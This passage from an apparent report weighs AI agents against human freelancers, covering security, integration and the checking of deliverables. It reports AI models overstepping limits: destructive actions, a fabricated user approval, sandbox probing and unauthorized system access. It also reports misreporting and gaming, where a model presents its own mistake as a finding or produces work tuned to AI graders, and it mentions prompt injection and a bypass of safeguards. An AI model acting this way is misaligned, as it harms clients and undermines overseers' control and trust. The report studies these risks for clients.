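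The chance that a client's job goes wrong depends on both these percentages and how often the agent meets an attack, which is unknown. If, for illustration, one job in 1,000 involved a web page containing an attack, the 6.5% rate would mean that about one job in 15,000 was hijacked. Real attackers know less about their target than Anthropic's testers did, so they may succeed less often. But one malicious page can target every agent that reads it, so an attacker doesn't need a high success rate against any particular client.

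The simplest protection is to avoid giving the agent both private files and internet access. A client can give it a folder with only the files for the job, or cut off its internet access while it works on confidential ones. The agent can make an animated logo just as well offline, but it needs the web to write a market report, so either a person has to collect the sources first or the client has to keep private files out of the job.

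### Agents that exceed their permissions

An agent can also cause harm even when nobody attacks it. According to the system card, Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. Early users also reported rare cases in which it acted as if they had approved a risky step when they hadn't. In one case at Anthropic, the model treated a request to publish a document as permission to overwrite a different file. In another, it made up a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change.

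Anthropic's monitoring found each of several kinds of such behavior in less than 0.01% of the model's responses during internal use, but a long job can take hundreds of responses. If one kind occurred in exactly 0.01% of responses and the cases were spread evenly, about 5% of jobs with 500 responses would include it. The true figure is lower by an unknown amount, and many of the cases would not harm a freelance client.

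In test environments, Anthropic also saw Mythos 5 occasionally probe the limits of its sandbox (a closed-off area meant to contain the agent) in ways the task didn't strictly require. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents outside tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

For a single freelance job, most of the protection comes from ordinary computer precautions. The client can put only copies of the files on a separate machine or user account that has no saved passwords. If the agent deletes or overwrites something, the client loses an afternoon at most. Setup takes about an hour, and upkeep takes almost no time.

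Protection takes more effort when the agent has to work on something live, such as an online shop. The client can require approval before the agent deletes, sends or pays for anything, but then someone must be available to answer. A person who approves fifty harmless requests in a row will probably stop reading them. Letting the agent work on a copy of the shop and publishing the changes by hand is slower but safer.

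Survey evidence on how often companies get this wrong is poor. Freelancer's *Most enterprises already had an AI agent security incident* (2026) reports that most companies that gave agents real access to their systems had already had a security incident, and that only three in ten isolate their riskiest agents. The article doesn't name the survey behind these figures or say how many companies took part or what counted as an incident, so a leaked customer database and an agent opening the wrong folder could count equally. Freelancer also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it is a marketplace and the article recommends hiring a person to check the agent's work. The article counts more than 680 such projects posted on the site in a month, which shows that some companies worry enough to pay for checking. Neither that count nor the other two figures, without the original survey,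 can establish how often agents cause harm.

### Losing access to the model

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government acted because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from searching for security flaws. Anthropic called the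 finding narrow and said other public models could do the same. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned on July 1. The outage lasted nearly 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It was long enough to miss most freelance deadlines, and it left 22 RLI projects untested at first.

Anthropic's other models kept working during the suspension, so a client could have moved a half-finished job to the weaker Opus 4.8. A second supplier offers better protection, and by the autumn switching would have meant little loss of quality, since GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as Opus 5.5 on the RLI. The protection is still incomplete, because one government can restrict access to both companies' models. In the same month as the suspension, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a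 small group of partners at the government's request. Using a second supplier also gives another company the client's files, adds another set of storage rules, and may require another round of consent.

Clients can also lose access to Fable 5 for a single request. Automatic filters flag requests on topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and admitted that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate varies widely by kind of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a rate of about 8% for the firm Artificial Analysis's tests, which are mostly science questions, and about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. On that exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 stepped in.

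A logo or a piece of furniture is unlikely to trigger the filters, but an animation of how a vaccine works or a brochure for a security company might. The material can matter as much as the brief. Claude Opus 5 has similar filters that are triggered less often, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that files and search results can also set them off.

What the client sees depends on the software. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically. A developer who connects to the model directly gets a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback. Anthropic initially hid one filter from users, the one against helping to build rival AI models. It apologized within two days and promised to show every switch, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Claude Code, however, recorded the switch in a log rather than in the answer, so a client who opens only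 the finished files could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. It is worth checking that log before concluding that Fable 5 can't do a job near the flagged topics.

### The same files in a freelancer's hands

Clients who hire freelancers on Upwork already send their files to strangers, who keep them on personal laptops, perhaps for years, with no automatic deletion and no record of who opened them. On storage alone, Anthropic's 30-day retention period may well be safer. But freelancers have a legal advantage because they can sign the client's own agreement and be held responsible for breaking it, while a small client has to accept Anthropic's terms as they are.

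Hiring a person doesn't necessarily keep the files away from an AI company, since many freelancers now use AI tools. A client who cares about this has to address it in the agreement and ask which tools and settings the freelancer uses.

A designer would ignore a line on a web page telling them to email the client's customer list to a stranger. People do fall for other tricks, such as a fake message from the client's boss, and there seem to be no figures comparing how easily people and AI models are fooled. But the same hidden text can work on thousands of copies of one model, while a trick that fools one freelancer may not work on the next.

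The biggest difference between a freelancer and an agent is how much each can access. A freelancer normally gets a folder of files and never touches the client's computer. An agent installed on the client's everyday work machine can often reach whatever the client can, including old contracts and saved passwords that the job doesn't require. The client can remove most of this difference by giving Fable 5 only the folder a freelancer would get, on a machine with nothing else on it. With that setup, security is a weak reason to prefer a person for a self-contained job with files the client owns. It is still a strong reason when the files belong to someone else who hasn't agreed to let an agent use them, or when the work has to happen inside the client's live systems.

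## Connecting the model to a company's systems and routines

Connecting an agent to a company's systems and routines can take several steps, each of which can easily be slow. To produce a monthly sales report, for example, the agent may have to fetch figures from the company's accounting software, follow a template that only the sales department uses, and get the result to four managers who each want it slightly differently. A lot of freelance work, such as making an animated logo from a folder of files, needs almost none of these steps. News items gave slow, multi-step integration at most companies as one reason Claude Fable 5 couldn't replace freelancers, but the evidence that most companies are slow is indirect.

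### What the RLI supplied ready-made

Researchers prepared the environment in which the RLI agents started work, but a company has to provide most of such an environment itself.

| In the RLI | At a company |
|---|---|
| A complete brief and every input file | Someone has to write the brief and find the files |
| A Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications | The company's own programs, often on Windows or a Mac, with a license for each |
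| A tool that lets the agent see the screen, click and type | The IT department has to allow an agent to control a machine |
| Up to 24 hours per project | A machine that stays on, and a person who is there when the agent gets stuck |
| A data-center graphics processor (an Nvidia A100) for projects that need one | A rented or purchased processor, for 3D and video work |
| File formats that evaluators could view in a web browser | Whatever formats colleagues and suppliers use |

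The Center for AI Safety names only free applications, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Inkscape for drawing, Kdenlive for video and LibreOffice for documents. Nobody had to buy a license or check whether its terms allow an AI agent to use the program. Many companies' designers work in Adobe Illustrator or AutoCAD, which run on Windows and Macs but not on Linux. An agent running on Linux would need a different machine to use them, and a license sold for one named person may not cover the agent.

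File formats cause similar trouble. Mazeika and colleagues converted Illustrator files to layered PDFs and dropped projects whose formats they couldn't support. The brief for the bathroom redesign let the designer deliver the 3D source file in SketchUp, 3ds Max or Blender format. An architecture firm that uses only SketchUp needs a SketchUp file, because a colleague has to open the model next month and move a wall. Converting a file from another format may keep the shapes but lose the parts that make it easy to edit.

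The team also tidied the briefs and input files. If a freelancer sent screenshots or low-resolution images, the team asked for better ones. Some professionals had delivered extra features, which the team left out of the brief and told evaluators to ignore. A regular customer may well expect such extras without writing them down.

The instructions for the 2025 agents that operated a desktop included a ready-made function they could call to correct a folder's permissions if a file wouldn't save. An employee with the same problem at a large company has to ask the IT department for help and wait for a fix.

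### The steps and what delays them

Companies go through much the same steps with any outside software that handles their data, and most of the delay comes from waiting for other people.

At a company with its own security, legal and purchasing staff, all three must approve Fable 5 before anyone connects it to the company's systems. Security staff ask where the data goes, and Anthropic's storage rule makes that harder to answer for Fable 5 than for models without one. Lawyers check the company's contracts with its customers, and purchasing staff negotiate the price and register the supplier. Each review may take only a few hours, but each department has a queue. For example, if three departments each needed two hours and had a two-week queue, the reviews would take six weeks if done one after another and two weeks if done at the same time. Reviews also take longer if nobody has decided what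 the agent is for, because security staff then have to consider everything it might do.

Next, the agent needs accounts on the company's programs. There are two ways to connect it to a program. One is a connector, which is software that passes specific requests from the model to the program, such as "list last month's invoices". A connector is fast, and the company can limit it to reading, but someone has to install or build it, and older programs may not support one. The other is to have the agent operate the program's ordinary screens as a person would. This works with almost any program, but it is slow, and a redesigned menu can cause errors. Either way, somebody has to decide what the agent may see and change. In many companies a different person is responsible for each program, so a report that draws on four programs needs approval from four people. Letting the agent use an employee's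 account is quicker, but it gives the agent access to everything the employee can reach and records its actions under the employee's name.

Collecting files and unwritten requirements is probably the step that companies underestimate most. Punto Informatico's *Come delegare metà del lavoro a Claude* describes a test suggested by Daisy Hollman, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team. An employee spends a whole working day inside Claude and notes every time they have to switch to another application or paste something in. Each interruption marks information that the model doesn't have. Hollman's team also began giving Claude unedited notes from its meetings, and now gets two or three code changes out of an average meeting, because the notes record why someone wants a change. Hollman works for the company that sells the model, but anyone can try the test in a day.

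This step is slow because some of what the agent needs to know isn't written down. The person who prepares the sales report knows that the March figures exclude a returned shipment and that one manager prints everything in black and white. They may not think to mention either fact until the agent gets it wrong.

Even when the information is in the company's systems, the agent may not handle it well. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks across several programs, agents had most trouble when they had to work out something that wasn't visible on the screen, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changed requirements, all of which are common when working with company files. Clark reports that the best agent got 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Unfinished work can do more harm in company systems than in a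 job like designing a logo. For example, an agent might cancel an order in one program but fail to stop the invoice in another, leaving an error that someone has to find. This part of the problem may shrink quickly, since the best scores on the first version of the test rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026.

A company should test the agent before giving it real work, and the trial takes longer than people expect because a few jobs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the agent does ten jobs and the company accepts eight of the results, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 49% to 94%. If the job is a monthly report, ten trials take ten months. Testing the agent on past reports is faster, but companies tend to keep the finished report and lose the emails that explained what should go in it.

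Someone also has to answer the agent's questions and accept or reject its work. In the RLI, nobody had to answer questions, and paid evaluators judged the work. At a company, the obvious candidate is whoever did the job before, but that person usually has a full schedule and may not want to train a replacement. If the company assigns nobody, the agent stops at its first question or guesses the answer.

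The last step never quite ends, because the model keeps changing. A company that took five months to approve and test Fable 5 would have finished at about the time the model's second successor, Fable 5.2, came out. It wouldn't have to start again, since most of the approval concerns the supplier and the accounts stay the same. But even a better model may lay out a table differently, which can break a program that reads the table. The company therefore has to repeat the trial, which is quick if it saved the test jobs and the results it accepted. It also has to fix the connection whenever a password expires, a program changes its menus or the person who answered the questions leaves.

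### How many companies have done it

McCrory (2026) writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that one in five American companies use AI in at least one part of their business, and two in five do in the information sector. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, doesn't name a survey or sample size for these figures. The wording is broad enough to include a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot. The share of companies with agents doing regular work in their systems is presumably much smaller. The figures also count companies rather than employees, so a two-person firm has the same weight as a bank.

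Small changes in wording can move such figures a lot. The share of businesses reporting current or expected AI use rose sharply after the US Census Bureau changed how it asks about AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). Comparing figures from before and after the change makes AI adoption look faster than it was.

In research published in March 2026, Anthropic found that language models could theoretically perform 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use of Claude covered about a third, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. The gap between what models could do and what people use them for may last for years, according to the article, while companies deal with legal constraints, technical integration and the need for human oversight.

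That list closely resembles the obstacles that the news items gave for Fable 5 in July, and it has a much better source. It is still an explanation, not a measurement. Usage data can show that people don't use Claude for a task, but not whether a lawyer forbade it, the connection was too hard to build, or the model did the task badly when someone tried. The data also leaves out tasks that people do only with a competitor's model, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

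None of these figures measures how long a company takes to go from deciding to use AI to using it regularly. The "years" are an expectation for the economy as a whole. A company that doesn't use AI may be stuck in a legal review, or it may have little use for AI, as a bricklaying firm might. Low adoption could mean that integration is slow at most companies, or that it is quick and most companies haven't tried it.

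### A company with few of these barriers

Anthropic can use the model without approving an outside supplier or sending its files to another company, and it has plenty of engineers who can build a connector. Its own use of the model is therefore a good way to see which obstacles remain when most of the usual ones are gone.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published in October. They combined employment records with data on AI use, output figures and staff surveys, and interviewed 17 employees. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four authors, including McCrory, are economists at Anthropic, while Wilmers is a professor at MIT and Catipon works for the software company Atlassian.

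Anthropic's agents passed its employees in total working hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees personally directed were working six hours for every human hour. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research departments.

The ratio depends heavily on how the researchers counted hours. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that they assumed a 40-hour week for each person. For agents, they added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes but apparently including shorter ones. Three subagents running at the same time for an hour therefore count as three hours, while an employee who works 60 hours counts as 40. The ratio shows that Anthropic's staff use agents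 constantly, but it doesn't mean that the agents do six times as much useful work.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in interactive sessions, where a person directs the agent, the agent spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for that person. At that rate, the agent in a ten-hour session works for two hours and waits for eight. Doubling the model's speed would shorten the session to nine hours, while halving the person's response time would shorten it to six.

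Not all of the waiting is wasted, because an employee who leaves one agent idle is often busy with another. The figure also doesn't separate the time people spent thinking from the time they spent away from their work. But for a company with a single agent and a deadline to meet, the person's response time would matter far more than the model's speed. The RLI doesn't measure this delay, because nobody had to respond to the agents it tested.

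Anthropic's staff have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents and building tools to monitor them. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between fall 2025 and spring 2026. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that written standing instructions for agents rose from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, more than two for each of Anthropic's about 3,500 employees. Those instructions record the kind of requirements that other companies haven't written down yet. Anthropic also discourages work in private messages and unrecorded meetings, where agents can't see it, a practice that not every company would want to copy.

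The study gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes under good conditions. Anthropic's non-technical employees went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026 (presumably per person), according to Financial Express, so the change from occasional to daily use took about nine months. Some of that time was spent waiting for better models, since one manager told the researchers that a new model had changed hiring needs almost overnight. A company that also needs approvals and connectors would probably take longer, unless starting with a model that already works saves it time.

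More agent activity doesn't lead to a proportional increase in finished work. Anthropic's engineers submitted about five times as many code changes in May 2026 as in December 2025, while invoices processed per employee in accounts payable rose by only 40%. Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, and found that output rose after adoption. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those with ambitious projects may have had more reason to do so.

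A working paper from outside Anthropic, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found a similar drop-off among more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Diario TI reports that successive generations of AI tools were associated with a 240% rise in code changes, an 80% rise in projects and a 30% rise in published releases. Part of the difference may arise because people still have to test and make decisions between writing code and releasing it. Smaller and less useful code changes would also produce this pattern.

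Wilmers and colleagues warn that much of the rest of the economy can't copy Anthropic's practices. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product transforms work. The finding about waiting is more believable because it does little to promote the product.

### How much of this a freelance job needs

A small client who wants one logo or one video can skip most of the steps. A café owner has no legal department, and the agent doesn't need an account in any of the café's systems. The owner still has to explain what they want, answer questions and judge the result, as they would with a human designer. For this client, Fable 5's low success rate is a much better reason to prefer a person than integration, which is a very weak one.

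Much of the work in the RLI, whose projects all end in a set of files, needs no connection to anyone's systems. Examples include the engagement ring, the tree-care advertisement and the floor plan. At most, the client has to ask for a format that their software can open.

The obstacle is serious for work that takes place inside a client's systems. The RLI's final set has no projects from Upwork's five categories of IT and networking work, which include database administration and software for managing customer relations. It also has none from virtual assistance, which can involve tasks such as managing someone's calendar and inbox. Human freelancers need accounts and explanations for these jobs too, but companies have much more experience giving logins to contractors than to agents.

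Many jobs fall somewhere in between, and the client can often make them self-contained. For example, an employee can export the sales figures to a spreadsheet, give the agent the spreadsheet and last month's report, and send out the result by hand. Whether a real connection would be better depends mostly on how often the job comes up. Suppose exporting and sending together take half an hour per job, and building the connection would take 40 hours of staff time. After 80 jobs, the connection would have saved the time it took to build, not counting maintenance. That would take about four months for a daily report and more than six years for a monthly one, by which time Fable 5 will be long out of use.

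Connecting the model to a client's systems would almost never be worth the effort for one-off jobs, which make up much of freelancing. The difficulty of integration mainly protects freelancers with long-running contracts, whose work already resembles an employee's. They know the client's systems and habits, which the client would have to write down before an agent could take over.

Large companies are an exception, because their approval rules apply even to small purchases. A bank may need the same security review to use Fable 5 for one poster as for a year of reports. If the bank has already approved Claude for something else, it needs to do little more than write a brief. Otherwise, hiring a designer it has worked with before may be quicker, even if the designer uses Fable 5 with the bank's permission.

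## Checking whether the work is acceptable

A client has to open and inspect the files Claude Fable 5 returns before accepting them, because work that looks good can have faults that make it unusable. Having another AI agent inspect the work is a poor substitute. When CAIS tried this on work from two recent models, people had rejected most of what the automated judge approved.

### Attractive pictures of bad models

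Fable 5's engagement ring looks good in its renders, which are pictures computed from a 3D model. The Center for AI Safety noticed only on closer examination that the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crude. This might not matter to a client who only wants a picture for a website, but it would matter to a jeweler who has to make the ring, because the prongs have to protect the two pointed ends of a marquise-cut stone, which chip easily.

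The bathroom project by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a worse fault, which a good-looking picture concealed. The client had supplied a scanned plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and renders of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator, and it showed a room that didn't exist in the 3D model, which had malformed shapes and no surface textures. A builder can't take measurements from such a picture, and a client who asked to see the same room from the doorway might get a different room.

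A client who opens the 3D file and turns it around will notice this within a minute, but one who looks only at the picture probably won't, and may only learn of it from the builder. Clients without the right software can open many files in the web-based viewer that the RLI's evaluators used. It is open source and supports dozens of formats, including SketchUp and AutoCAD files, but setting it up takes some technical skill.

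Mazeika and colleagues trained their evaluators to look for several faults that are common in AI work, and a client needs no professional training to find them:

- An image made of pixels where the brief asks for vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. Zooming far into a logo exposes this.
- Garbled or meaningless text inside a picture.
- Inconsistencies between files, which are easiest to spot with the files open side by side.

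Checking will probably take longer as the work gets better, because obvious errors become rarer. The RLI's evaluators averaged 11.4 minutes in 2025, and Mazeika and colleagues expected that time to rise. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work, experts took more than an hour on average for each comparison (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators in both studies could compare the work with a professional's version, which a client ordering something new doesn't have.

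### A second agent as critic

CAIS noticed that agents tend to overrate their own output and rarely look at it critically. It therefore added a second agent to its July 2026 set-up, in what it calls a worker-critic loop:

1. The worker agent reads the brief and produces the deliverable.
2. The critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would.
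3. The worker revises the files in response to the critic's objections.
4. The critic checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until the critic is satisfied or the project reaches its budget.

CAIS says the loop made extra budget more useful. A client can and probably should set up a similar loop, since the critic may catch a missing file or a misspelled name before a person reviews the work.

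But the critic's approval is weak evidence that the work is acceptable. People rejected 202 of the 240 deliverables Fable 5 produced under this loop. CAIS hasn't published how many of those the critic had approved, but it chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust. Suppose a quarter of the projects (60) stopped at a limit and the critic approved the other 180. Since people accepted only 38 deliverables, at least 142 of the approved ones, or 79%, would still have been unacceptable.

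Repeated review makes this worse. If a critic wrongly passes a piece of bad work 10% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, bad work submitted five times has a 41% chance of getting through. In practice the verdicts are not independent and some revisions do fix the fault, so the real figure could be much lower. The worker may still fix only the faults the critic detects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but an automated critic would be a poor check on a model with this habit.

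Telling an agent to check its own work also has limits. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its files carefully and turn them into images to inspect the layout. GPT-5 then inspected its files this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%.

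Newer models are better at checking their own work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 questions and verifies its work, which may partly explain its higher automation rate. Even so, more than half of its RLI deliverables were not acceptable.

### CAIS's automated judge

Unlike a critic, which helps improve the work, a judge only has to decide whether to accept it. CAIS built an automated judge because human scoring was getting expensive. The judge was an agent running on a leading AI model that CAIS doesn't name. It opened both the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

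CAIS first calibrated the judge on four older agents: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of their combined work, so CAIS adjusted a single threshold until the judge approved about the same share. That is about 32 of 960 deliverables if each agent attempted all 240 projects. The judge may have approved different deliverables from the ones people accepted, and CAIS gives no project-by-project comparison.

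Then CAIS applied the judge, with the same threshold, to two newer models. The numbers of projects here are inferred from the published percentages.

| Model | Accepted by people | Approved by the judge | Wrong approvals, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 28 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 25 of 45 |

The last column assumes that the judge approved every deliverable that people accepted. Even in that best case, 56% of its approvals for Opus 4.8 and 65% for GPT-5.5 were wrong. If the judge instead rejected five of the 20 Opus 4.8 deliverables that people accepted, 30 of its 45 approvals for that model were wrong. A client who paid for whatever the judge approved would usually pay for work that a person would have rejected.

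The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, though this seems to be based on only six models. CAIS concluded that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work is acceptable. A ranking is also of little use to a client, who needs to know whether a particular floor plan is right.

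CAIS published no judge results for Fable 5, so nobody outside CAIS knows how much the judge would overrate its work, but the results for other models give some reason to worry. Even if every approval was wrong, the judge passed at most about 3.4% of the unacceptable work from the four older agents. It passed at least 11% to 12% of the unacceptable work from the two newer models. Its rate of wrongly approving bad work therefore at least tripled within about a generation of models, presumably because the newer models' failures looked more like successes.

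If the judge had still approved 12% of bad deliverables for Fable 5, it would have approved about 24 of the 202 bad ones and at most 38 good ones, so about four in ten approvals would have been wrong. For Fable 5.2, with 99 good deliverables and 141 bad ones, the same calculation gives about one wrong approval in seven. An equally lenient judge becomes more useful as the model improves because there is less bad work to approve. This holds only if the judge doesn't become more lenient, as it did last time.

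Even a judge this lenient can save some work if a client with many deliverables uses it only to decide which ones to inspect first. In the best case, 44% of the Opus 4.8 deliverables it approved were acceptable, compared with 8% of all Opus 4.8 deliverables. The client would still have to check each deliverable before accepting it, and might miss some good work that the judge rejected. Sorting doesn't help a client who has only one deliverable, such as a logo.

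### Why the judge was too lenient

CAIS explains that judging a deliverable takes many of the same skills as making it. The judge has to open the files in the right professional software, use it competently and assess the work as a client would. An agent that can't use a 3D program competently can't build a good bathroom in it or tell that someone else's is malformed. GPT-5.5's picture would fool any judge that didn't open the 3D project and inspect the shapes.

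This is convincing for the bathroom, but probably incomplete. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, but only 17.9% on the RLI. Fable 5.2 scored only slightly higher on the computer-use test, at 89.3%, but more than twice as high on the RLI. The computer-use test may not cover the programs that a 3D artist or architect needs, which could explain some of the difference. But a model may also be able to use a program well and still be unable to tell whether a ring looks good. A judge with that weakness would approve a bad ring even after opening the right file.

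Favoritism is another possible explanation for the error. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. Favoritism toward one company's models can't explain the whole error, because CAIS's judge overrated both an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. The risk of favoritism is still a good reason for a client not to let Fable 5 judge its own work. A client who uses another company's model as the judge has to send the files to that company too.

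### OpenAI's grader and newer attempts

OpenAI had faced a similar problem a year earlier with GDPval. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. OpenAI also built an automated grader, running on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons for 220 tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They calculated the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, then averaged this over all comparisons. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% among experts.

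The gap of five percentage points matters more than it sounds because tossing a coin would score 50% on this measure. Experts beat the coin by about 21 points, while the grader beat it by about 16, or three-quarters as much. The grader agreed less well with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models, and it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, displayed some fonts incorrectly and had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

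These results look much better than CAIS's, but GDPval's figure measures agreement on individual comparisons, while CAIS reported only total approval rates. A grader could agree with experts fairly often and still be too generous overall. GDPval's tasks also more often involve documents, slides and spreadsheets, which an AI can inspect more easily than animations or 3D models.

No result published since July 2026 shows an automated judge matching human judges on the RLI's files. Scale Labs, which runs the human scoring, says that judgments such as whether an architectural plan is correct can't be reliably automated. OpenAI now uses an internal test called GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but the article reports only score gains and doesn't compare graders with people. Even for written work, RAND describes AI graders as biased,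 easily thrown off and out of line with expert judgment, especially in specialized fields.

The video-editing test by Gupta and colleagues may offer a better method, since it covers one kind of work and calibrates its AI judges on the votes of professional editors. An agency that orders hundreds of similar videos could copy this method, but would have to recalibrate whenever it switched to a much stronger model, because CAIS's threshold failed at that point. A client with a few unrelated jobs would spend more time calibrating the judge than looking at the work.

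### What a client can check alone

Code is often the easiest work to check, because the client can run it. For an interactive chart, the client can check that it opens in a browser and compare a dozen of its figures with the source. The models also do this kind of work fairly well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task from their test in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work.

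However, running something only checks what the client thinks to test. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Because the code had run and the report had a conclusion, only someone who wondered why so many answers were missing would have caught the mistake.

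For work with a definite answer, a client can also run the job more than once. IBTimes UK cites OpenAI's figure that, in a test of spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If two runs give different totals, the client knows at least one is wrong, but runs that agree may still contain the same mistake. A better test is a job the client already knows the answer to, such as last year's accounts.

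Matters of taste are harder to put into a test, but a person can often judge them at a glance. When Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic and gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's style, it crammed so much into the chart that it communicated nothing clearly. A checklist can miss this kind of flaw. In Anthropic's results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met almost the same share of the listed requirements, 61.2% and 61.8%. But Opus 5.5 was 189 points ahead in the head-to-head ratings, which on the usual Elo scale means that judges would prefer its work about three times out of four.

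People don't always agree about taste either. When the RLI's evaluators compared two AI deliverables, with ties allowed, they gave the same verdict only 56.9% of the time, although they rarely gave opposite ones. This doesn't matter for a birthday invitation, where only the client's opinion counts. But an advertisement is worth showing to a few likely customers, because the client may like something that they don't.

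Work is hardest to check when only an expert can see that it is wrong. On the first version of AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 had the best score of any model but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by combining several sources. Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are therefore harder to describe.

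A client can miss such an omission. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a homeowner who had moved out of her condo asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. The agent correctly answered that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if a sale fell through and selling dragged on. Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI companies and has an interest in showing that such tests are needed, but anyone can check the tax rule.

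Anna could have verified everything the agent wrote and still missed the problem, because the agent left out the deadline. She could ask a second agent what might go wrong if the sale is delayed, and it might well find the deadline, but she would have to know to ask about delays. An accountant would know to ask, but reading all of her records to make sure nothing else is missing would mean doing much of the job she gave to the agent.

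## Having a person correct or finish the work

According to news coverage, difficult work still needs human oversight, which can mean at least four things. A person can clarify the brief, tell the agent what is wrong so that it can try again, repair the files by hand, or take responsibility for the result. The time required varies widely. Answering a question about a banner size takes a minute, while repairing a set of bad illustrations can take longer than drawing new ones.

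### Clarifying the brief

Clarifying the brief is usually the cheapest kind of help, and the client can do it without professional skill. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, estimates that clarifying an unclear goal raises an agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points. But the agents requested information only 8.5% to 10.7% of the time with all but one of the agent programs tested.

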